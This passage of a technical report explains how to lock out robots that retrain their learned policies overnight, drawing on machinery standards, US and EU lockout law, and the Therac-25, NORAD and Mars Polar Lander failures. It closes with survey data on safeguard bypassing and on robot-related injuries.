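| A | Part of the safety-related system, either making its decisions (A1) or supporting it, for example with diagnostics (A2) | A learned detector that stops the arm when it sees a hand |
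| B | A tool that engineers use to develop the safety system | A program that writes part of the safety controller's code |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly, for example by making it act more often | The picking policy while the arm works |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of sufficient separation and control | The picking policy while the arm rehearses under an independent lockout |

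At night the policy is at level D, where the safety argument is about the separation and engineers can make it with ordinary methods. The policy qualifies for level D only if the rehearsal computer cannot release the lockout. At 06:00 the same policy returns to level C, where each odd movement it makes is another demand on the light curtain or the speed limit.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II doesn't fully meet those standards, but known methods can compensate. For Class III, no such methods are known. A deep network that reads camera images would normally be in Class II or III, because nobody can review billions of parameters as they would code. In one design the report describes, a simpler conventional function supervises the AI and keeps its behaviour within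 set limits.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes practice and sets no requirements for makers to comply with. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements. The working group planned three parts, covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. Both documents are relevant to robots that stay powered and depend on a learned filter, but makers don't need either one to justify an STO lockout, which contains no AI.

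### US lockout/tagout law

In American law, "lockout" has a narrower meaning than "actuation lockout" does in this report. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, protects people who service or maintain machines. A worker moves an energy-isolating device, such as a disconnect switch, to its off position and fastens it there with a personal padlock. If the device can't take a padlock, the worker may attach a warning tag instead, which is called "tagout".

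This rule defines an energy-isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the release or transmission of energy, and it expressly excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices. A software mode flag therefore does not qualify. Safe torque off (STO) does not qualify either, however low its rate of dangerous failures (PFH), because it blocks signals inside a drive that remains connected to its power supply.

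Rehearsal by itself doesn't trigger the rule, since nobody is servicing the robot. A warehouse can rely on STO all night as long as people keep out of the machine. A technician who reaches into the gripper at 23:30 to free a jammed parcel is servicing the robot, and needs the disconnect and the padlock. The rule exempts minor, routine tasks during normal production if there is other effective protection, but an arm parked for training is not in production.

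If the training computer has its own power supply, a training run can continue while the robot's power is locked off so people can work safely. European law can allow this. It requires lockable isolators where reconnection could endanger someone, but it lets certain circuits stay connected, for example to hold parts or protect information, if the manufacturer takes special steps to protect operators.

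US and EU rules both accept unplugging a machine as a way to isolate it from power. In the US, the worker must have exclusive control of the plug, while in the EU, the worker must be able to check that it is still out from anywhere they have access to. A robot with a battery also needs a battery disconnect, because the battery can still power it when the charger is unplugged.

The padlock is the only barrier in this section that a schedule cannot override. Normally only the worker who fitted it may remove it. If the technician is still inside the cell at 06:00, the drives will have no power, whatever commands the robot's software issues.

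American employers have disputed how far OSHA's lockout rule reaches. The rule applies to "unexpected" energization, and in *Reich v. General Motors* (1996) a federal appeals court held that it did not cover machines whose start-up steps and warning signals gave workers clear notice. A horn sounded just before a robot starts would be a weak basis for the same argument, because it protects only someone who hears it, understands it and has time to get out. In 2019 OSHA asked for comments on whether modern control circuits could be safe enough for some servicing tasks, and on how the rule should treat robots. ANSI/ASSP Z244.1, a voluntary American standard, already allows alternatives to a padlock after a risk assessment, but following it doesn't excuse an employer from the OSHA rule.

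### A robot that trains from 22:00 to 06:00

In this example, the warehouse arm from earlier is inside a fence with one gate. A switch connected to a safety controller detects whether the gate is open. The arm picks from 06:00 to 22:00 and trains for the other eight hours. Its selector stays in automatic mode. The safety controller holds the STO lockout, and the training computer cannot release it.

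| State | What the arm is doing | What ends the state | Who or what may end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Picking objects, with the gate closed | The clock reaches 22:00 | Any person or program, since anything may ask for a stop |
| Parking | Emptying its gripper and lowering itself into a cradle | The cradle switch closes and every joint is at rest | The safety controller |
| Locking | Losing torque | Every drive reports torque off | The safety controller, which then tells the computer it may rehearse |
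| Rehearsing | Lying still while the computer trains the policy | The clock reaches 06:00 or training finishes | The scheduler, which can end the training but not the lockout |
| Waiting | Lying still, with its command queues empty | Someone checks the cell, then presses and releases the reset button | A trained person at the cell |
| Ready | Holding still, with torque permitted | A separate start command | The same person |
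| Fault | Lying still after any check has failed | Repair and a full test of the lockout | Maintenance staff, who then return the arm to "waiting" |

Any program, even a faulty one, may stop the arm, because an unnecessary stop only wastes time. Only the safety controller and a person can bring the arm closer to moving. The software resets the joint targets before the arm enters the "ready" state, as it should whenever a lockout ends.

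If the power fails for ten seconds at 03:00, the training computer and the safety controller both restart. The controller must come back with the lockout on, and the computer must wait for new confirmation that torque is off before it resumes rehearsing. A design that started in "working" mode whenever power returned would break the rule on restored power, at an hour when a cleaner might be alone in the building.

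This version follows the human-reset rule throughout, so the arm does nothing until someone arrives to reset it. If the first shift starts at 07:00, the owner loses one working hour in sixteen. With 60 arms and 30 seconds for each check, the last arm starts another half hour later. An owner will soon want to reset all 60 from a desk, or let the scheduler do it. Resetting them from a desk with no view of the cells violates the requirement that the person resetting an arm can see its danger zone.

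### When the robot may restart by itself

ISO 13849-1's reset rule applies after a safeguard has stopped the machine, but the arm stopped at 22:00 on a schedule. If nobody opens the gate all night, the 06:00 restart falls under the standard's separate rule on starting and restarting (5.2.3 in the 2015 edition), which allows an automatic restart only if a hazardous situation cannot exist. The European Union's exception for automatic mode sets much the same condition.

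Suppose a cleaner opens the gate at 02:00, sweeps the floor and closes the gate again. Opening the gate sends a stop command to the safety controller. Unless the risk assessment shows that nobody could remain inside, the arm then needs a manual reset and should not move at 06:00 without one. The safety controller therefore has to monitor the gate all night, including while STO is on and the drives have no torque. If it ignores the gate during that time, it will respond at 06:00 as if nobody had entered. After a power cut, the controller may have no record of whether anyone came in, so a power cut should also lead to a manual reset.

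For an unattended restart at 06:00, the owner would need to show at least the following:

- **Nobody can be within reach.** A gate switch detects an opening, and a light curtain detects someone crossing it. Neither detects a person who has gone through and is now standing inside. The cell needs sensors that cover the whole floor, or it must be too small for a person to stand in with the gate shut.
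- **Nothing has tripped overnight.** There has been no open gate, power cut or drive fault since the arm parked.
- **The permission comes from the safety controller.** The scheduler can ask for a restart, but the safety controller checks the conditions and releases the lockout. The training software has no part in it.
- **People nearby get a warning.** The EU law requires a signal before starting if the operator can't check the danger zone and the controls can't block a start while someone is in it. An arm that restarts unattended should have the block, and a horn is a sensible addition.
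- **The new policy stays within the limits that the risk assessment assumed.** Those are the limits on speed, force and workspace that the safety controller enforces.

Standards allow some machines to restart automatically. ISO 12100 permits a guard that starts the machine when the operator closes it, which saves time on a small press that someone loads by hand every few seconds. This is allowed only if the machine's cycle is short, no part of a person can fit between the closed guard and the danger, and a fault cannot cause a start. If the guard stays open longer than a preset time, typically about one cycle, closing it no longer starts the machine and the operator has to reset it. The reasoning is that a person who stepped away for three seconds still knows what is inside the guard. Nobody knows that after eight hours of rehearsal, so the overnight arm has to rely on sensors.

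The Machinery Regulation also lets a remote supervisor start autonomous mobile machinery, but only when the supervisor can see the area where it moves and works, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. One person with cameras could therefore re-enable a fleet from a control room, one robot at a time, so a human would still decide each restart without having to be near the robot. This depends on the person actually looking each time, which gets harder to ensure as they work through the fleet.

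The last condition in the list is the hardest to meet because the policy that would start at 06:00 is new. The Regulation requires a deliberate start after a significant change in operating conditions, and a retrained policy could well be such a change. The automatic-mode exception covers these changes too, but the owner has to show that the new policy creates no hazardous situation. This is feasible behind a full fence with floor sensors, where even a very bad policy can only damage the goods. On an open floor, people work beside the arm, so the policy's behaviour is part of the hazard, and checking the gates and drives cannot show that the policy is safe.

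One way around this is to separate the restart from the update. At 06:00 the arm restarts by itself with yesterday's policy, which has already run for a shift. The new policy stays in storage until someone is present to load it and watch the first picks at reduced speed. The owner gets the early start and goes only an hour or so without whatever the arm learned overnight.

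## What accident investigations found

Standards for resets and mode changes guard against failures that have already happened in other machines. In the best-documented cases, investigators traced the failure to a counter, a batch of test data or a signal left over from an earlier phase. Although none of these machines was a robot that trained on rollouts, each acted on information that was false or belonged to a different situation, as a rehearsing robot would if it carried out an imagined action.

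### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. Leveson and Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), pieced together the history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. The software faults behind three of the overdoses are fairly well established, but the causes of the other three remain uncertain.

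The machine produced a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper ones, the electrons struck a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the dose. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In a third position, called field light, the beam was supposed to stay off while a mirror let the operator aim with ordinary light.

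The main danger was a beam that didn't match the turntable. AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits, and its hardware could work without the computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and chose not to duplicate all of those interlocks and circuits. The software moved the turntable, checked its position and turned on the beam, so a software error could cause a mismatch and prevent the machine from detecting it.

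### The counter that returned to zero

On 17 January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, moved the turntable to the field-light position to check a patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position. The console displayed "beam ready", so he turned on the beam, but the mirror was still in the beam's path.

The patient should have received 86 rads. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200 rads. The machine paused after a few seconds without showing a dose, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. Over the two attempts, the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads. He already had terminal cancer, and died that April from complications related to the overdose.

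The software was supposed to block the beam whenever the turntable was in the wrong position. It did this in three steps:

1. While the machine was waiting for the setup to finish, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. On each pass, it added one to a variable called Class3. Any value except zero meant that the turntable's position needed checking.
2. A second routine, running alongside the first, read Class3. If the value was not zero, it checked the turntable and recorded a fault if the position was wrong. If the value was zero, it skipped the check.
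3. Set-Up Test looked for recorded faults. If it found none, it let the treatment go ahead.

Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 therefore gave zero. Starting from zero, with the turntable in the wrong position throughout, the passes went like this:

| Pass | Class3 | Position check | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Runs | The software blocks the beam |
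| 255 | 255 | Runs | The software blocks the beam |
| 256 | 0 | Skipped | The software can allow the beam |
| 257 | 1 | Runs | The software blocks the beam, unless treatment has already gone ahead |

The accident happened because the operator gave the "set" command just as Class3 returned to zero. The software's scheduler started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once each time, the gap in protection lasted a tenth of a second and recurred every 25.6 seconds. A command given at random would have had a 1 in 256 chance of falling in the gap, and a tester who gave it 100 times would have had a 68 percent chance of never seeing the fault. These odds are not the risk per treatment, because nobody recorded how often operators gave the command with the turntable in that position.

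AECL's correction was to set Class3 to a fixed value other than zero on every pass, instead of adding one.

A robot's software could contain the same mistake. Suppose the control software counts the rollouts in each rehearsal and treats any count above zero as "rehearsing". A one-byte counter returns to zero every 256 rollouts, so if the robot simulated a thousand grasps overnight, the software would treat it as working normally three times, after the 256th, 512th and 768th grasps.

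A larger counter only postpones the problem. The training runs for walking robots described earlier simulate up to about a billion steps each (4,096 robots × 100 steps × 2,500 iterations). If nobody reset it, a 32-bit counter of those steps would return to zero during the fifth full run, after about 4.3 billion steps. The stricter flag described earlier avoids this problem because it doesn't count anything and must read exactly "live" before the motors can move.

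### Eight seconds of editing

The two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986 had a different cause. Both times, the operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and corrected it. She had made this correction many times and did it quickly.

The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's bending magnets. It was supposed to check for changes to the prescription during that time, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first part. If the operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, the screen showed the new mode and the turntable moved to its electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

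The first patient's prescribed dose that day was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died five months later. The second patient died three weeks after his treatment.

This was a race between two software tasks, one of the flag failures listed earlier, and it was just as hard to find by testing. After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault. The hospital returned it to service on 7 April, and the second accident happened on 11 April. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, which Hager could do only after practising typing fast enough.

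The machine's measurements made matters worse. After the first overdose, the display showed 6 units delivered out of a requested 202 because the radiation had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose. The operator, who was used to harmless pauses, pressed the key to proceed and gave the patient a second dose. She could not hear or see him because the intercom was broken and the video display was unplugged that day.

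A rehearsing robot needs a sensor to confirm that it is still, but that sensor could fail in a way that makes a moving robot appear still. A speed sensor with a broken wire may read zero, as it would for a joint at rest. One defence is to check that the sensor registers normal movement while the robot parks. If the signal then disappears instead of settling at zero, the system locks the robot out and calls for repair. A second sensor of a different kind, such as a camera fixed to the wall, would catch failures that this check misses.

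### The same error behind hardware interlocks

The Therac-20 shared some software with the Therac-25, including the programming error that caused the Tyler overdoses, but nobody noticed the error in the Therac-20 until after those accidents. At the University of Chicago, which used its Therac-20 for teaching, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students started, then not at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that this happened when the prescription was edited in certain ways. New students made many mistakes at the console and corrected them in unusual ways, which triggered the error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error blew fuses instead of injuring patients.

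This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in these cases, and it strongly favours a lockout that doesn't depend on software. The machines did differ in other ways, and Leveson and Turner do not report that the Therac-20 had the counter error from Yakima. But the protective circuits guarded against a fault their designers didn't know about, and a software check written for known faults might have missed it.

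The Chicago fuses had been tripping ever since the university acquired the machine. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the two machines shared software routines. Hardware that makes an error harmless can also keep it hidden. A torque lockout could hide errors even better than a fuse, because a locked arm does nothing when it receives a stray command. The drive or a separate monitor should therefore record every motion command that arrives during a lockout, and somebody should trace each one to its source. Otherwise the owner may learn of the error only when the lockout fails, or when somebody copies the software to a robot without a lockout.

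### The numbers AECL gave

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it. AECL gave the box labelled "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, but the analysis did not justify the figure.

Its stated assumptions help explain why the figure was so low. AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It therefore considered only computer failures caused by faulty components or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The errors at Tyler and Yakima were programming errors, which AECL had excluded.

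A reader could easily mistake 4 × 10⁻⁹ for one of the similarly small figures that drive manufacturers publish for safe torque off. Anyone who sees such a figure for a robot's software flag should ask whether it includes programming errors, because a figure that covers only the chance of a memory chip failing leaves out most of the ways a flag can go wrong.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they redesigned the switch logic and told hospitals, including one in Yakima, that the new arrangement was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a Yakima patient developed striped burns that December, the staff didn't believe that the machine could be responsible, and their physicist later gave the claimed improvement as one of the reasons.

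### The hardware added afterwards

In September 1985, an independent consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate check on the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install it then, and four of the six accidents happened after the consultant's recommendation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded after the last accident that software alone could not ensure the machine's safety. In February 1987, at the request of US and Canadian regulators, AECL advised hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL's final plan, in July, corrected the known programming errors and added several pieces of hardware:

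- a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts off the beam after a single pulse above a safe level
- a sensor that measures the turntable's angle and shows it to the operator
- interlocks that keep the beam off when the turntable is in the field-light position or between positions, or when the target and filter are missing from an X-ray treatment
- a foot switch that the operator must hold down while certain parts of the machine move.

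A position interlock would have prevented the 1987 accident in Yakima, because the turntable was in a forbidden position. It might not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, because the turntable was in the right position for the treatment shown on the screen. The single-pulse circuit protects against both kinds of accident because it measures the radiation itself, regardless of what went wrong. Safe torque off has a similar advantage over a check for one particular error.

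The FDA official Ed Miller wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. A robot's owner could reasonably take the same view of rehearsal software, as long as the lockout is independent of it.

### Simulated missiles at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's air-defence computers falsely showed a mass attack, and senior officers held an emergency conference to assess the threat. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, attributed the false alarm to simulated data in the computer system that processed real warnings. The auditors wrote that this and two later false alarms had "nearly caused an international crisis".

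GAO reported that someone inadvertently fed data from a test scenario into the live warning computers, at a time when NORAD still tested software on the live system. Its account mentions no tape, though in a popular version of the story a technician loads a training tape by mistake. Better labels might have been enough if the problem was one wrong tape, but not if it was testing on the live system, where one mistake by even a careful technician could cause a false alarm.

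NORAD separated testing from live operations by building a $16 million test site in Colorado Springs, away from the command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, with computers that worked like the live ones. GAO expected this to stop test data from causing another false alert. The prediction was sensible, but GAO made it within two years of the incident, too soon to show that the separation had worked.

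The equivalent for a robot is the separate training computer described earlier, which costs far less than $16 million because it doesn't have to duplicate the robot. Both arrangements have the same weak point. NORAD still had to move finished software from the test site to the mountain, and a robot's owner still has to load the new policy.

Two more false alarms, on 3 and 6 June 1980, are equally relevant to rehearsal. NORAD regularly sent messages to other command posts to test its communication lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning and differed only in having zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty component replaced the zeros with other numbers, so the command posts received reports of a mass attack.

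NORAD gave line tests their own format so that a damaged test could not be mistaken for a warning. It added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the information it was based on. It also installed a display in its command post that showed what it was sending to the other command posts.

Requiring a valid code on every motor command would be especially useful in robots, because imagined and real commands normally look identical. A builder could make the motor controller ignore any command without a valid code, and keep the key that generates the codes where the rehearsal program can't access it. With a 32-bit code, a misdirected or corrupted command would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of carrying a valid code by luck. The code would not protect against mistakes in the program that holds the key, such as accepting an imagined target and signing it as real. It would be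 most useful on a robot that has to rehearse with its motors powered.

### The Mars Polar Lander's leftover signal

NASA never heard from its Mars Polar Lander after it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. A review board at JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the descent engines had probably shut down too early. The board could not confirm this because the lander sent no data during its descent. It considered six other explanations plausible, including a landing site too rough to survive and a loss of control in the final descent.

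Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that was meant to detect contact with the ground so that the software could stop the engines. The board thought that the failure most likely unfolded as follows:

1. The legs opened while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The movement made at least one sensor produce a brief false signal. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two readings in a row, and this one did.
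2. The software should have ignored touchdown signals at this stage, but it stored the false one.
3. The lander separated from its parachute and descended on its engines.
4. At a height of 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals. It found the stored one and shut down the engines.

The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second when its engines stopped. Mars's gravity, about 3.7 metres per second squared, would have done the rest:

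impact speed = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second, so the impact would have had about 84 times the planned energy.

Tests on a development model, on the flight lander itself and on the legs of a later lander all produced false signals when the legs opened, and most lasted long enough for the software to accept. JPL therefore considered it almost certain that at least one of the lander's three legs would have produced one. Nobody can establish whether the lander survived long enough for the signal to matter. If the parachute or heat shield failed first, the software error made no difference.

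Several chances to catch the error had passed. Thomas Young, who chaired a separate review, told a House committee in *Testimony of Thomas Young* that no software requirement called for clearing false signals before using the sensors. According to Spaceflight Now, Young also explained that the builder, Lockheed Martin, had run a full-scale test of the legs before launch, but with the touchdown sensors wrongly wired, so they produced no signals. Engineers corrected the wiring, but NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) records that they did not then repeat the full test.

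Shortly before the landing, more than 50 senior engineers reviewed the descent and drew up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing convinced them that the problem could not occur, but the description was wrong. Watching a lockout block a real command is better evidence that it works than reading a description of how it should work.

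JPL recommended correcting the touchdown software for the next lander and adding communications during its descent. It also recommended that missions in general include tests that deliberately introduce faults, and repeated the old spaceflight principle that systems should be tested in the form in which they will fly.

A robot coming out of rehearsal is in much the same position as the lander at 40 metres. Its software starts to act on signals it had been ignoring, and any stored signal takes effect at once. Stored motor commands and joint targets are the obvious dangers, but a stored press of the reset button could also be dangerous. Suppose a cleaner wiping the control panel at 02:00 presses and releases the button. The controller ignores the press because the arm is rehearsing, but keeps it in memory. When the arm enters its waiting state at 06:00, the controller reads the stored press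 and treats it as confirmation that a person has just checked the cell. Requiring the button to be released before a reset takes effect doesn't prevent this, because the cleaner did release it.

The remedy is to clear stored signals when the controller starts acting on them, and to accept only a press that begins afterwards. An independent check on whether the signal is plausible would also help. The lander's software began acting on touchdown signals because the lander was at an altitude of 40 metres, which was evidence that it had not touched down. Similarly, a robot controller could reject a reset if the floor sensors show that somebody is in the cell.

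A test in line with JPL's recommendations would deliberately introduce a fault. With nobody in reach and the arm's force limited, a technician could leave a false target a tenth of a radian from the arm's true position, store a false reset press, and then end the lockout normally. The arm should stay still. The technician should repeat the test after any change to the software or wiring, the step the lander's builders missed.

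Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so later missions could not be sure why it was lost. The project had left out communications for that phase to save money, which JPL thought was defensible for a single project but not for a programme that meant to land on Mars again. The same reasoning applies to a fleet of robots, because a fault in one may be present in all of them. Each robot should therefore keep a detailed record of commands, flags and joint positions for the few seconds before and after movement is re-enabled, on a device that keeps working if the main computer fails.

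### A key left in the programming position

In 2017, intruders tampered with Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where staff had left a physical key in the position that allows reprogramming. A robot's safety controller could raise an alarm whenever its key is left in that position.

### How much the cases can prove

A case report can prove that a failure is possible, which is useful when a designer denies it. AECL told two hospitals that its machine could not have caused their patients' injuries, and one reproduced overdose was enough to refute that. A good report also describes the mechanism in enough detail for engineers to look for it in other machines, as Borger did with the Therac-20.

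Safeguards added after an accident may not prevent another if the investigation missed the cause. AECL attributed the Hamilton overdose to a switch. Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those at Yakima. After the first Yakima overdose, the staff suspected the patient's heating pad and X-rayed it to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin. They didn't match, and the hospital recorded the cause as unknown. The staff looked again only after a second overdose a year later.

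These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Investigators study accidents that caused serious harm or alarm, and the same faults may have occurred many times without either. Many harmful events are also never investigated. Leveson and Turner cite a study by congressional auditors which found that the FDA learned of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Robot records have the same gap wherever harmless twitches go unreported.

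The Therac-25 is unusual in that the number of machines is known, but six accidents among eleven machines don't give a risk per treatment, because nobody published the number of treatments or counted the overdoses too small to notice. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. At 95 percent confidence, that record is consistent with a risk as high as 0.6 percent per patient. It was also out of date by the end, because the fault depended on the operator's typing speed and she had become faster with practice. An accident rate measured on one robot could also become outdated when the robot's software, schedule or staff change.

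The owner of a fleet can measure the missing rate of stray commands during rehearsal without waiting for an accident, by logging the commands that robots receive under lockout. The earlier estimate of unwanted movements assumed one stray command per 1,000 hours, for illustration only. At that rate, a hundred robots rehearsing for eight hours a night would log about 24 stray commands over a 30-day month, or 24,000 robot-hours. If the log showed 2,000, the software would need attention before anyone relied on the lockout to keep blocking its stray commands.

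## How often protective devices are bypassed, and who is hurt by robots

The failure rate (PFH) a manufacturer calculates for a lockout excludes the chance that somebody deliberately disables it. People disable machine safeguards often enough that Germany's accident insurers have surveyed the practice twice. Neither survey covered lockouts on robots that plan or learn offline, but the reasons people gave for disabling safeguards can help a designer judge which lockouts staff would disable.

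### Two German surveys

For the first survey, in 2004, a team from the insurers and their research institutes collected 940 questionnaires, mainly about metalworking firms. About 65 percent came from inspectors and workplace safety specialists. Respondents estimated that almost 37 percent of the safeguards on machines were permanently or temporarily out of action (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*). The firms' own safety specialists estimated just under a third.

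These figures are opinions rather than counts, because respondents to the questionnaire gave the percentage of safeguards they believed people had bypassed. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, has put the questionnaire online. The team ruled out inspecting every firm because visiting about 133,000 of them would have paralysed the inspectorates for years.

The second survey ran from 2020 to 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that the survey reached its 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media.

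| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | Mainly metalworking | All |
| What respondents estimated | Share of safeguards bypassed | Share of machines with bypassed safeguards |
| Average answer | Almost 37 percent | 27.2 percent (10 percent permanently, 17.2 percent temporarily) |

The drop from 37 to 27 percent doesn't show that bypassing has become rarer, because the two surveys used different questions and covered different industries. If one of a machine's five guards is bypassed, the second survey counts the whole machine, while the first counts only one safeguard in five. In wood and metal firms alone, the second survey's figure was 39.6 percent of machines. Most respondents thought bypassing had declined over the previous decade, but that is also an opinion.

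An average of answers can also differ from the true share of machines with bypassed safeguards. Suppose a workshop with 10 machines reports 50 percent and a factory with 1,000 reports 10 percent. The average answer is 30 percent, but only 105 of the 1,010 machines, or about 10 percent, have bypassed safeguards. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees reported a higher share than those from large firms (37.1 against 23.1 percent), so 27.2 percent may be too high. But safety specialists won't see every bypass, especially those that staff remove before an inspection.

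The International Social Security Association (ISSA) reports that German and Swiss accident insurers found the bypassing of protective devices to be very widespread, although the 37 percent it quotes is the German figure.

### Why people bypass safeguards

When respondents to the first survey gave reasons for bypassing in their own words, 43 percent of their answers concerned time: working faster (22 percent), pressure of time or targets (14 percent) and higher output (7 percent).

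Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire about 202 bypassed machines that they had found on routine visits or that staff had pointed out. Most were machining centres, presses, mills and lathes. When asked how the bypass helped, 23 percent of operators said it sped up the work. Others wanted to watch the process, clear faults more efficiently or set up the machine faster. Of the machines bypassed for set-up or automatic running, 30 to 40 percent offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working.

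The second survey had similar results. When asked which tasks most often led people to bypass safeguards, 63.3 percent of respondents chose troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1 percent chose set-up and adjustment, and 51.1 percent chose repair. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) blames most bypassing on safeguards that don't suit the way people have to operate the machine.

Several of the first survey's other findings matter for a robot lockout:

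- **Bypassing was easy.** It took about 12 minutes on average, and around three-quarters of cases needed no great effort, such as making or buying a tool.
- **People left the bypass in place.** In 69 percent of cases where someone had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, it stayed bypassed when the machine went back to automatic running.
- **Operators saw little danger.** On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the added danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2.
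- **Some manufacturers helped.** In 10 of the 202 cases, the means of bypassing, such as a code or a key, came with the machine.

Apfeld and colleagues warn that their sample may over-represent bypasses that an inspector can see, compared with changes in software. An inspector can see a pulled-out switch or a wire across two terminals, but if staff disabled a robot's software mode flag, a survey like this one would probably miss it.

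It is uncertain how many injuries bypassing causes. The inspectors recorded 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, but bypassing may not have caused all of them. The 940 respondents blamed it for nearly a quarter of machine accidents. German insurers recorded about 677,000 non-fatal machine accidents between 1996 and 2000, so a quarter would be roughly 170,000. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives a much lower figure of about 10,000 injuries a year, for a later period. At the time of the first survey, the insurers' accident statistics could not show how many injuries bypassing caused because they had no code for it.

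### Robot deaths and injuries in US records

The US government's census of fatal work injuries also had no separate code for robots. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) therefore searched the census's written descriptions for words such as "robot", "autonomous" and "driverless", then read each match to check that a robot was involved.

The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person. At least 24 of the 41 deaths (59 percent) happened during maintenance. Of the 17 descriptions that specified the maintenance task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Much the same work leads people to bypass safeguards in Germany.

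Layne gives no total for unexpected start-ups, but some of the deaths the article describes involved one. In one case, a driverless forklift reactivated while a worker was removing debris from it. The maintenance figure is a minimum because many descriptions were short. It rose from 42 percent in the first half of the period to 73 percent in the second, but the descriptions also became more detailed, so the rise may not be real.

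Even the number of deaths depends on how researchers search for them. NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, who works there, covered two more years but found only 41. The most likely reason is that Layne defined "robot" differently, and Layne believes 41 is probably too low.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. The team used the written reports to sort the accidents by task and cause, and concluded that the reports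 need more structure and detail.

The largest collection, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, March 2026), began with 2,399 claims containing keywords likely to indicate a robot. Three reviewers read each claim and found that 1,076 involved one. About 85 percent of these were for medical care alone or no more than seven days off work.

These claims include injuries other than those from robots hitting people. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58 percent, overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, for 21 percent, and falls, slips and trips for 11 percent. The published categories don't include maintenance, set-up or unexpected start-up.

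Suresh and colleagues did try to establish whether the robot had power at the time, which is the closest any of these studies comes to the question of a lockout:

| Was the robot powered? | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 522 | 48.5 percent |
| No | 202 | 18.8 percent |
| Not clear from the claim | 352 | 32.7 percent |

The share of claims involving a powered robot could therefore be from 49 to 81 percent, depending on how many of the unclear cases involved one. A torque lockout would not have prevented the injuries in the 202 claims where the robot was unpowered.

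The number of claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest better safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all the firms. They also think their total is too low, partly because most very large employers insure themselves and some injured workers never file a claim.

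### No category for rehearsal

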